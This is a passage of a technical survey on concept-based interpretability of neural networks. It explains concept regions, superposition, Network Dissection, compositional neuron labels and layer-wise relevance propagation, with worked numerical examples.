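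In a simplified version, the layer has a single neuron, whose activation z is 1 for tigers, 2 for lions, 3 for zebras and 4 for cows. With the classes numbered in that order, the score of class k is k × z − k²/2. For a lion, the four scores are 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0, so the network correctly predicts "lion", and it also classifies the other three species correctly. The striped animals are at 1 and 3, with lions between them at 2, so no cut-off on z separates them from the others. Because the layer has only one dimension, there is no other direction or subspace to try.

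Crabbé and van der Schaar represent the concept as a region instead. The user supplies examples with and without stripes. The concept density at a point is its average closeness to the striped examples minus its average closeness to the others. A common measure of closeness is exp(−(γd)²), where d is the distance and γ is a constant. With γ = 1 and one example per species, the density is about 0.33 at the tigers, −0.14 at the lions, 0.14 at the zebras and −0.33 at the cows. The region for stripes is where the density is positive, and here it consists of separate pieces. In practice, they draw the boundary with a support vector classifier, which gives a similar result using only some of the examples.

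The regions were tested on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. On new examples, the regions were substantially more accurate than linear classifiers, especially in the last layers. At the second-to-last layer of the bird network, their average accuracy was 93%.

This flexibility has several drawbacks. A region has no single concept vector. The direction in which the density rises fastest can serve as a local one, but it changes from photograph to photograph. A lion at 1.6 would gain stripes by moving down towards the tigers, while a lion at 2.4 would gain them by moving up towards the zebras. The method also cannot turn densities back into activations, so it cannot divide a class score among the concepts. The completeness property that Crabbé and van der Schaar prove is about pixels, whose contributions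 add up to the density of one concept.

The network may also make no use of the region. In the example, every class score is a weighted sum of z, so the network never computes whether an animal is striped. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that, just before a linear last layer, linear subspaces are the most general structure the rest of the network can separate. Curved regions make more sense at earlier layers, where non-linear layers follow. But a flexible enough classifier trained on the pixels could also detect wheels, so high accuracy at any layer shows only that the information is present.

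The same problem affects how Crabbé and van der Schaar link concepts to classes. Their score for "zebra" and "stripes" is the proportion of zebra photographs that fall in the stripes region, so it does not depend on the later part of the network. They compared this score with the proportion of examples in each class that people had labelled with the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for Kim and colleagues' sensitivity-based score. This test favours the region-based score, because the network's output for a class can be insensitive to a concept that is present in every example of the class.

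In their medical case study, they trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict whether a patient died of it. They then looked in the network for the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. Linear classifiers recognised the grades with 90 to 100% accuracy, so this case didn't need curved boundaries.

### Why neurons might be special

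The best reason to look for concepts in single neurons, rather than in the many other directions available, is the activation function. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero in each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the axes.

Suppose two neurons have the values (2, −1) before a ReLU, which turns them into (2, 0). The same point has coordinates 0.4 and 2.2 along the rotated axes v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0.8, −0.6). Both coordinates are positive, so a ReLU applied along these axes would leave the point at (2, −1). Rotating the layer therefore changes what the network computes.

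In a purely linear layer, no set of axes is special. In the earlier example, activations of (2, 1) and class weights of (3, 4) gave a score of 10. Along the rotated axes, the activations are (2, 1) and the weights are (5, 0), so the score is still 2 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 10. Rotating the whole layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights would give a network with different neurons but identical outputs.

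*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a privileged basis as a set of axes that the network's design makes special. Convolutional layers have one, but word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words, do not, so it makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate of an embedding means.

A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to align with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues point to neurons in an image classifier that clearly detect curves, and in *Feature Visualization*, neurons also seemed more interpretable than random directions. But the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study of image networks by Szegedy and colleagues, in which single neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. It also cites 2020 work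 by Geva and colleagues, in which neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. The evidence on random directions depends partly on what people consider interpretable. Network Dissection includes a more objective test, which rotates a layer and recounts the channels that match labelled concepts.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Even with preferred axes, a layer may not have enough neurons for all the concepts it could usefully represent. Elhage and colleagues studied this problem in small networks for which they had defined all the concepts (they call them "features") themselves. The input x lists the strength of each concept in an imaginary photograph. Most strengths are zero, and the others are random numbers between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer neurons, h, and then tries to recover it:

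h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one concept. To recover a concept's strength, the network takes the dot product of h with the concept's direction, adds a constant from b, and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each concept's importance.

With five concepts and two neurons, the number of concepts the network stores depends on how rare they are. If the concepts are always present, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If each concept is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more concepts than there are neurons, in overlapping directions, is called superposition.

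Elhage and colleagues describe the best arrangement of three equally important and equally rare concepts in two neurons as an equilateral triangle, with the arrows 120° apart. For example, the arrows can be a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87), with the constants at zero. The dot product of any two arrows is −0.5.

| Concepts present | Activations of the two neurons | Dot products with a, b, c | After the ReLU |
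|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only a is present, the ReLU removes the incorrect negative readings for the other two, and the result is exact. When a and b are both present, each reduces the other's reading by 0.5, so both read 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, their arrows sum to zero, so all three readings are 0.

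Whether the triangle is better than storing only two of the concepts depends on how often the concepts occur together. Suppose each concept is fully present in 5% of photographs, independently of the others, and absent from the rest. Two or more occur together in only 0.7% of photographs, and the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. Storing two concepts perfectly and always guessing 0.05 for the third gives an error of about 0.05. If each concept is present in half of the photographs, the triangle's error rises to 0.56, while storing two concepts and guessing 0.5 for the third gives an error of only 0.25.

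The triangle also makes the neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Neuron 1's activation is 1 for concept a and −0.5 for b and c, while neuron 2's activations for b and c have opposite signs. Rotating the triangle doesn't change this. Each of the three concepts has to affect at least one of the two neurons, so at least one neuron must respond to two concepts.

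However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two concepts along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) fit into two neurons without overlapping, but each neuron responds to both concepts. Rotating the axes would give one concept per neuron here, whereas superposition would require a list with more directions than neurons.

The networks so far had no ReLU on the compressed layer, so its axes were not special. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU there, using ten concepts and five neurons. When the concepts were common, each neuron represented a single concept and the network dropped the rest. With somewhat rarer concepts, the three most important ones kept their own neurons, and the next three shared the remaining two. When each concept was present at most 4% of the time, each corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of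 neurons. A single network can therefore contain some neurons with one meaning and others with several, which supports both sides of the argument about neurons. But the networks shown were the best of a thousand for each setting, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much applies to real networks.

When Elhage and colleagues made the concepts in a set always appear together, the network tended to give them perpendicular directions. With two sets of ten such concepts in a ten-dimensional layer, the directions were nearly perpendicular within each set but overlapped between sets. Related concepts may therefore be closer to perpendicular than Vielhaben and colleagues suggest. If real networks behave this way, PCA could work on photographs of one kind, such as animals, even though it would fail on all photographs together.

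### Neurons that respond to an absence

In the triangle, two of neuron 1's concepts lower its activation. People usually interpret a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most, which would reveal only concept a. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study this limitation in image classifiers. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation.

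Hesse and colleagues' simplest example is a small network that they built by hand to detect motion. One output subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, so it is high when something moves right and nothing moves left. The images that activate it most show only rightward motion, so they don't reveal that leftward motion suppresses it. The same is true of any neuron that a concept suppresses, since images containing that concept activate it less. A heatmap of one of these images doesn't reveal the suppression either, because it can only highlight what is in the image. Hesse and colleagues therefore also look for the images that activate a neuron least, and calculate heatmaps for a class on images of other classes. They measure activations before the ReLU, because after it a suppressed neuron and a merely inactive one both have the value zero.

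In a test of trained networks, a small patch was pasted into a corner of the 100 images that most activated each channel or neuron near the output. For a VGG19, an older image classifier, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. For a ResNet-50, the values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where the values were −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24. Random patches also disturb the image, so the additional drop with the least activating patches is good evidence of suppression. It does not show that the patches for a given channel have anything in common that a person could name.

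Hesse and colleagues show a ResNet-50 channel that is important for the class "Border Collie" and is suppressed by features of another breed, the Leonberger. Such a channel could help distinguish similar breeds, though the evidence consists of a few illustrative cases.

An encoded absence can also hide a bias. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch next to it. A common remedy is to penalise the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. A network trained this way recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17% when a patch was added. It had apparently learned that a missing patch meant a malignant lesion. Penalising the use of the missing patch as well raised recognition of malignant lesions with a patch from 17% to 43%.

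Hesse and colleagues extend their definition from neurons to directions. A direction v encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the dot product of v with the layer's values before the activation function. This is less remarkable for directions than for neurons, because the opposite direction, −v, then responds to the concept's presence. Their experiments are on single channels and neurons.

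Superposition complicates the interpretation. In the triangle, adding concept b lowers the reading along a from 1 to 0.5. Under this definition, the direction of a therefore encodes the absence of b, even though the two arrows are arranged that way only to save space. Elhage and colleagues also found that their networks tended to use opposite directions for concepts that never occur together. Different dog breeds rarely appear in the same photograph, so some of the suppression between breeds might come from such packing. The patch experiment cannot distinguish this packing from a network that relies on the absence of a concept.

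### When one method's concepts contain another's

Whether a method allows negative amounts of a concept also affects how we compare two lists of concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) considers methods whose concept scores are never negative. Such a method can build any activation that is a sum of non-negative amounts of its concept vectors, and these activations form a cone. One method can recover a second method's concept if the vector for that concept lies in the first method's cone. If all of the second method's vectors lie in that cone, then so does the second method's whole cone.

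For example, the cone of the concept vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) is the wedge between them. It contains their sum, (2, 1), but not (0, 1), which requires subtracting (1, 0) from (1, 1). A method that allows negative scores could build every point in the plane from the same two vectors, so being in the cone is a stricter condition than being a weighted sum with weights of any sign.

Rocchi and colleagues apply this idea to two kinds of model. A concept bottleneck model learns to score concepts that people have named, and predicts the class from those scores. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each list of activations from a few of them. More than one set of directions can give a good reconstruction, so they use the bottleneck model as a partial reference. They consider a sparse autoencoder more plausible if non-negative combinations of a few of its directions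 can reproduce the bottleneck model's concept vectors. They don't expect the reverse, since the autoencoder may learn many concepts that nobody has labelled.

The requirement to use only a few directions is essential because the cone can otherwise contain every possible concept, including meaningless ones. For example, every vector in the plane is a non-negative combination of the triangle's three arrows. The larger the set of directions, the weaker the evidence, by itself, that a concept in their cone is meaningful.

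Containment can also fail when two methods agree. A bottleneck model measures activations by taking their dot product with its concept vectors, whereas an autoencoder builds activations from its directions. To measure the amount of (1, 0) in a sum of multiples of (1, 0) and (1, 1), a bottleneck model has to use the vector (1, −1), which lies outside the cone. Rocchi and colleagues combine several measures, including how well the concept scores match, and say that none is sufficient by itself.

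The cone account also covers fewer methods than claimed. It is meant to include methods based on perpendicular directions, such as PCA, but PCA scores can be negative, so PCA concepts do not form a cone in this sense.

The table compares the definitions just before a linear last layer, where dividing a class score is simplest. When a method keeps only some of the directions, the sum includes the leftover term.

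| Definition | A concept it can express | A concept it cannot express | Typical methods | Can relevances sum to the class score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron or channel | Wheels, if one channel responds to them alone | Wheels spread over several channels | Network Dissection, concept relevance propagation | Yes, over all channels |
| Perpendicular directions | Wheels along (0.6, 0.8) | Snout and ears at an acute angle | PCA | Yes |
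| Arbitrary directions | Snout and ears at an acute angle | Wheels at every viewing angle, arranged in a circle | Linear classifiers, NMF, sparse autoencoders | Yes, if the method rebuilds activations as a weighted sum; not for a separately trained concept vector alone |
| Subspaces | Wheels at every viewing angle | Stripes that alternate with plain coats along a line | Multi-dimensional concept discovery | Yes, and uniquely if no basis vector is a combination of the others |
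| Regions with curved boundaries | Stripes that alternate with plain coats | Concepts whose examples are mixed with the others | Concept activation regions | No |

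## Matching neurons and channels to labelled concepts

Researchers can check directly whether the channels of real networks match nameable concepts. They show a network images in which people have marked concepts such as wheels, dogs and grass, and compare these marks with each channel's activations. Most of these studies observe the network without changing it.

### How Network Dissection scores a channel

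Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged five collections of labelled images into one, called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Their procedure for each channel has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and collect the channel's map of activations.
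2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the channel's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the labelled pixels of every concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept, divided by the number in at least one of them. Both numbers are totals over many images.

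Suppose there are only two photographs. In the first, the mask covers 300 pixels and wheels cover 500, with 200 pixels in both, so 600 are in at least one. In the second, the mask covers 100 pixels of a face and wheels cover 400 pixels elsewhere, so none are in both and 500 are in at least one. The channel's IoU for wheels is (200 + 0) / (600 + 500), or about 0.18.

Bau and colleagues label each channel with the concept that has the highest IoU, and call the channel a detector if this IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is so low that a mask of 100 pixels and a concept of 420 pixels reach it with only 20 pixels in common, which leaves four-fifths of the mask outside the concept. But a high threshold would rule out large concepts. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even when the whole mask lies within the concept. Bau and colleagues report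 that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They score a layer by the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

To check the labels, raters looked at the 15 images that most activated each channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise scenes. Among the channels that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatic label for 37% in the first convolutional layer and 71% in the fifth and last. They accepted labels written by other people for 82% and 91% of these channels, respectively. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper from the same group, breaks these results down by type of concept. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of object labels but only 39% of texture labels.

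Some errors arise because the method can only assign labels from Broden. For example, it labelled one channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". A channel that responds to something with no label in Broden may receive a poor match or none.

The number of matches also depends on the layer's width. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 channels and simplified the layers after it, accuracy changed by only half a percentage point, but many more concepts had a detector. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few more. The first increase may have occurred because some concepts had shared channels in the narrower layer, as in superposition, but the experiment does not test this.

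### Rotating the layer

Network Dissection tests over a thousand concepts and sets a low threshold for a match, so many directions might match some concept. Bau and colleagues therefore tested whether channels match concepts more often than other directions do. They rotated the axes of AlexNet's fifth layer at random, so that each new axis was a weighted mixture of the 256 original channels, and ran Network Dissection again. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if concepts were equally easy to find in every direction. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation.

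Later layers can undo such a rotation exactly, and Zhou and colleagues showed that a network can also learn to work with rotated activations. They retrained the later layers of a scene classifier separately on the original and rotated activations, reaching accuracies of 51.9% and 51.7%. They then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts fell in both.

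These results are strong evidence that the channels of such networks are better aligned with nameable concepts than random directions. They also help explain why Szegedy and colleagues found no difference between the two in 2013. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a random mixture seemed to detect heads consistently in the images that activated it most, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single channel's. People who look only at the top images may therefore overrate random directions.

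Accurate networks do not always show this alignment. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, substantially reduced the number of matched concepts, although accuracy was slightly higher with it (50.5% compared with 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

The rotation test also compares channels only with random mixtures, so a direction chosen specifically for wheels could still match wheels better than any channel.

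### Combining channels

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) looked for such directions in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the same labelled images. They applied the same 0.5% threshold, so each channel is either on or off at each position. They then learned one weight per channel for each concept. A position belongs to the concept if the weights of the channels that are on there add up to more than zero.

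For example, suppose that wheels and faces each cover 100 pixels, and that channel 1 is on for both while channel 2 is on only for faces. Channel 1 has an IoU of 100/200 = 0.5 with wheels, and channel 2 has an IoU of 0. With weights of 2 and −3, the total is 2 on wheels and −1 on faces, so the combination marks exactly the wheels and has an IoU of 1. Channel 2 improves the result even though it never responds to wheels.

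A single channel is a special case of a combination, so a combination has an unfair advantage on the images used to learn its weights. Fong and Vedaldi therefore compared the two on separate images. The combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 92% of 682 concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. In another task, they used each channel's average activation to predict whether an image contained a concept at all. The combination did at least as well for about 88% of concepts in both layers, and for some colours it performed up to four times as well as a single channel.

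Most of the failures seem to come from a lack of data. On the prediction task, a single channel outperformed the combination for 133 concepts in the fifth layer, and 103 of these had at most 20 training examples. On the marking task, the combination also performed poorly on very small objects.

To find out how many channels a concept needed, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights and learned new weights for them. Marking where a concept appeared worked best with about 8 of the fifth layer's 256 channels for materials and parts, about 16 for objects and about 128 for colours. Predicting whether a concept was present stopped improving at about 50 channels for most types of concept, but at about 15 for scenes. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the 16-channel version and Network Dissection as baselines.

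These figures are estimates of how many channels help a classifier, not how many the network itself uses for a concept. The number that helps depends on the task and the amount of data. For materials and parts, performance fell when more channels were available, because the weights became harder to learn.

Concepts also share channels. One channel in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the channels were each the best match for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable in that layer because there were almost 11 concepts for every channel.

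Fong and Vedaldi also looked at images one at a time. For many images of dogs and trains, the best single channel had an IoU of zero, often because none of its activations reached the threshold. A channel labelled "dog" based on the whole dataset may therefore miss many individual dogs. A concept with no matching channel may still be spread across many channels.

However, the learned weights may reflect things that merely accompany the concept. The weights for predicting whether an image contained a wheel were most similar to those for "headlight", "car", "bicycle" and "road", while the weights for marking the wheels were most similar to those for "bicycle", "motorbike", "carriage" and "wheelchair". A classifier that only has to predict whether wheels are present can get many answers right by detecting the road. The same problem can affect the concept vectors of Kim and colleagues, who also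 learn them from whole images.

### Labelling a channel with a formula

A channel may also match its label poorly because no single word describes what it responds to. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allows labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

Suppose a channel's mask covers 100 pixels, 40 on sheep and 40 on cows, and that sheep and cows each cover 200 pixels in total. The mask's IoU with "sheep" is 40 / (100 + 200 − 40), or about 0.15. Its IoU with "sheep OR cow" is 80 / (100 + 400 − 80), or about 0.19.

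Because there are far too many formulas to try them all, Mu and Andreas start with the best single concepts, extend each by one more concept in every possible way, keep the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeat. They applied this search to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One channel that Network Dissection would label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, responded to many kinds of sports field but not to football fields. Its ten-concept formula had an IoU of 0.17.

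The increase is partly due to the extra freedom of a longer formula, so it is also necessary to check that the formulas make sense. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic. Some formulas indirectly described a concept missing from Broden, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" for a channel that responded to vertical rails. Someone who read only the formula might have called that channel polysemantic.

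They also studied a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The labels were words, parts of speech and how much the two sentences overlapped. One neuron was active mainly when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it made the model more likely to answer "contradiction". Another, active when the sentences shared most of their words, made "follows" more likely.

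Such rules are often wrong, and the model was less accurate on inputs that activated the neurons with the best-matching formulas (the correlation between IoU and accuracy was −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. A close match to labelled concepts therefore doesn't by itself show that a neuron helps the model get the right answer.

### Weaker activations

These masks all contain only the strongest 0.5% of activations, but weaker activations also affect later layers. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide each channel's non-zero activations into five ranges with a standard clustering algorithm, then search for a three-concept formula for each range. To make this practical, their search rules out formulas that cannot have the highest score, which reduces the average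 number they have to score fully from about 40,000 per channel to 129.

The table gives their results for the last layer of a ResNet-18. In that layer, the strongest 0.5% of activations had an average IoU of 0.05 with single concepts and 0.08 with three-concept formulas.

| Activation range | Average IoU | Channels with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% |
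| Third | 0.12 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest range has the highest IoU but the least informative labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same labels when they ran the search on untrained networks, and call them default labels. A large mask can overlap with a common label by chance. For example, if the mask and the label each cover a random half of the pixels, a quarter of the pixels are in both and three-quarters are in at least one, so the IoU is 0.33. IoU scores are therefore comparable only between masks of similar size. Running any method of this kind on an untrained network is a useful check.

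The middle ranges often had specific labels, which Network Dissection would miss. In one channel, the labels described streets in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. Another channel had unrelated labels in different ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 channels and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the full range, though they caution that these judgements are subjective. The 85% isn't directly comparable with Mu and Andreas's 31%, because La Rosa and colleagues count a channel as polysemantic unless the labels of all five ranges are related.

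They repeated the analysis on a DenseNet-161 layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative. The middle range, which contained the values near zero, received default labels in 95% of the channels, while the lowest and highest ranges each received them in only 5%. So strongly negative activations matched specific concepts about as often as strongly positive ones. This fits Hesse and colleagues' finding that some concepts suppress a channel.

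### Readings from language and tabular models

Text has no pixels to compare with a mask, so studies of language models usually compare a neuron's activations on inputs with and without a concept. The result depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) tries to measure this dependence in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code with 147,456 neurons in the layers studied. The concepts are elements of Python, such as the "for" loop.

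For each element, Wilam generates one set of prompts containing it and another containing the same word in a different role, such as "for" inside a comment. The surrounding code varies at the rates found in a large collection of Python files. A neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two sets, divided by how much its activation normally varies at that kind of position. If its activation averages 3 on loops and 1 on other uses of "for", and normally varies by 1, the score is 2.

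Wilam then generates all the prompts a second time, with new surroundings, to see how much the scores change. The two lists of scores were very similar, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores, about 7,400 for each concept, were also largely the same. The two top-5% sets for "for" loops shared 87% of their neurons, compared with 5% for random sets.

The overlap was much smaller when the same word had two roles. The top neurons for the word "for" in a loop and in a list comprehension, a compact way of building a list, overlapped by only about 25%. Even the same loop shared only 49% of its top neurons between indented and unindented code. Neither the word alone nor its role alone determines which neurons rank highest. Many of these neurons also ranked highly for several Python elements, so they are not dedicated to one concept.

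The scores still depended on the choice of prompts. Changing how often different surroundings occur moved the scores by a median of 2.3 times as much as generating new prompts did. For eight compound statements, including "for", the two sets of prompts also differed in which other statements appeared nearby, so the scores for these eight may partly reflect those other statements. Because the cut-off is always 5%, the size of the set of top neurons doesn't show how many neurons a concept needs. Removing the top neurons harmed the model's predictions more than removing random ones for 14 of the 16 elements tested, but all of this evidence comes from a single model.

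Wilam also trained linear classifiers to separate the two sets of prompts. On the neurons of an untrained model, the classifiers' median accuracy was already 80%, compared with 50% when the labels were shuffled. Learned weights can therefore recover a concept reasonably well from an untrained network, which is another reason not to treat a successful combination of neurons as proof that training the network created a representation of the concept.

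Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) looked for neurons that respond to only one concept. They ran TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables, on records of emergency patients. The concepts were diagnostic codes, and the model predicted four outcomes, including death in hospital and transfer to intensive care.

For each concept, which here is a diagnosis, the 2,304 neurons are ranked by mutual information, a measure of how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether the patient has that diagnosis. A neuron's surprisal for the concept is −log(p), where p is the proportion of neurons that rank at least as high. Its selectivity for the concept is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. For example, a neuron with a surprisal of 6 for one diagnosis and a total of 2 for all the others has a selectivity of 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75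 for the first.

The highest possible surprisal is log(2,304), or 7.74. Some neurons reached it, but this is weak evidence of a match, since one neuron has to rank first for every concept even if no neuron is closely related to that concept. Selectivity is more informative. Its highest value was 0.73, for a neuron matched to congenital malformations in predicting transfer to intensive care. A neuron matched to transport accidents reached 0.62 in predicting hospital admission. The results for the best neurons on the other two outcomes were not statistically significant.

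Knauer and Rodner conclude that a few neurons are moderately selective but that none responds almost exclusively to one concept. Even this may overstate the selectivity, because their significance test treats neurons and diagnoses as independent, although neurons in one network are connected and many diagnoses are related. Selectivity also tends to be higher when the list of concepts is shorter.

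### Informative units and units the network uses

A channel can match the concept "wheel" perfectly and still have no effect on the output if every later weight attached to it is zero. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) describes a method for distinguishing units that only carry information from units that the network also uses. The method is designed for networks that predict DNA activity. The concepts in this case are motifs, short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins recognise.

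Instead of starting with labelled concepts, the method looks for units that help predict the true activity. Units with strongly correlated scores form clusters, and the clusters form a tree that runs from the whole layer down to single units. The test for a cluster has three steps:

1. Predict the true activity from the units outside the cluster.
2. Predict the scores of the units in the cluster from the same outside units.
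3. Check whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. If they are, the cluster contains information that the rest of the layer lacks.

Testing begins with the whole layer and moves down to smaller clusters only after a positive result. The p-value threshold is stricter for smaller clusters. In a layer of 32 units, it is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.05 × 8/32 = 0.0125 for a cluster of 8 units, and about 0.0016 for a single unit. If the individual tests are valid, the chance of any false positive in the entire tree of clusters is at most 5%.

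A unit's score can be its activation or its relevance to the output, calculated with the method of Achtibat and colleagues. Activation shows whether a unit carries information, while relevance also depends on whether later layers use that information.

A simulation with 32 motifs and one unit per motif tested this distinction. Half of the motifs affected the true activity, and the network used half of the units, with all four combinations equally common. With enough data, the tests on activations found the informative units, including those that the network ignored. The tests on relevance found only the informative units that the network used. The false positive rate stayed close to 5%. By contrast, the units with the highest average scores included a wrong one in almost every run.

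Strongly correlated units were harder to separate. When two units detected motifs that nearly always occurred together, the method usually found the pair but needed thousands of DNA sequences to identify each unit individually. A negative result for a single unit is therefore not evidence that the unit carries no information.

In a network that predicts how accessible DNA is in 12 types of zebrafish cell, the method selected 112 of 352 units. Many of them matched known motifs. For example, a unit relevant to endoderm cells matched the motif of GATA2, a protein with a known role in those cells. These matches are encouraging because the network received no information about motifs during training. Here the method limited the chance of any false positive across the five layers to 2.5%, but this guarantee covers only the selection of units, not the motifs assigned to them.

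The relevance test is also limited because it selects only units that are both used and informative. In the simulation, it correctly excluded eight units that the network used but whose motifs had no effect on the true activity. A researcher who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a misleading background would need to find units like these.

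## Relevance through channels and sensitivity along concept vectors

A channel that matches a label may still have no effect on the output, so an explanation also has to connect the concept to the decision. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, divides the output score for one photograph among the channels, and each channel's share is its relevance. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, measures sensitivity by moving the activations slightly along a concept vector and checking whether the score rises.

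### Passing a score back through the layers

CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts with an output score and works backwards to the input, one layer at a time. At each step, a neuron hands its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight connecting it to j, and zⱼ is the sum of these products over all inputs of j. The relevance of neuron i is the total it receives from the layer above.

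In the two-channel layer with activations (2, 1) and class weights (3, 4), the channels contribute 6 and 4 to the "vehicle" score of 10, so these are their relevances. Suppose the image has only two pixels. Pixel A contributes 1.5 to channel 1 and 0.25 to channel 2, and pixel B contributes 0.5 and 0.75.

| | From channel 1 | From channel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 6 × 1.5/2 = 4.5 | 4 × 0.25/1 = 1 | 5.5 |
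| Pixel B | 6 × 0.5/2 = 1.5 | 4 × 0.75/1 = 3 | 4.5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The relevances add up to 10 in both layers. This property, called conservation, holds because the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ for each neuron add up to 1. A ReLU doesn't affect the total, since LRP passes relevance through it unchanged.

In practice, some relevance can be lost before it reaches the pixels, because most neurons add a constant, or bias, to their weighted sum. Suppose 0.5 of channel 1's activation comes from this constant and the pixels contribute 1 and 0.5. If zⱼ includes the constant, the pixels receive 3 and 1.5, and the remaining 1.5 goes to the constant. If zⱼ leaves it out, the pixels receive 4 and 2, which preserves the total of 6 but credits them with the constant's share.

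Many versions of LRP also add a small stabilising term, ε, to the denominator. Without it, the shares become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 would turn into shares of 30 and −29. With an ε of 0.1, the shares shrink to 15 and −14.5, but they add up to only 0.5 because ε absorbs the rest. LRP therefore conserves relevance exactly only when neither constants nor stabilising terms absorb any of it.

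Conservation is a form of attribution completeness, and more than one rule for dividing relevance can satisfy it. Achtibat and colleagues apply different rules in different parts of a network.

When zⱼ includes the constants, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient-times-input in networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Channel 1, with an activation of 2 and a sensitivity of 3, has a relevance of 6. Yeh and colleagues likewise classify the ε version of LRP as a variant of gradient-based explanation. Relevance thus differs from sensitivity mainly in that it also depends on how active the neuron is.

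### One heatmap per channel

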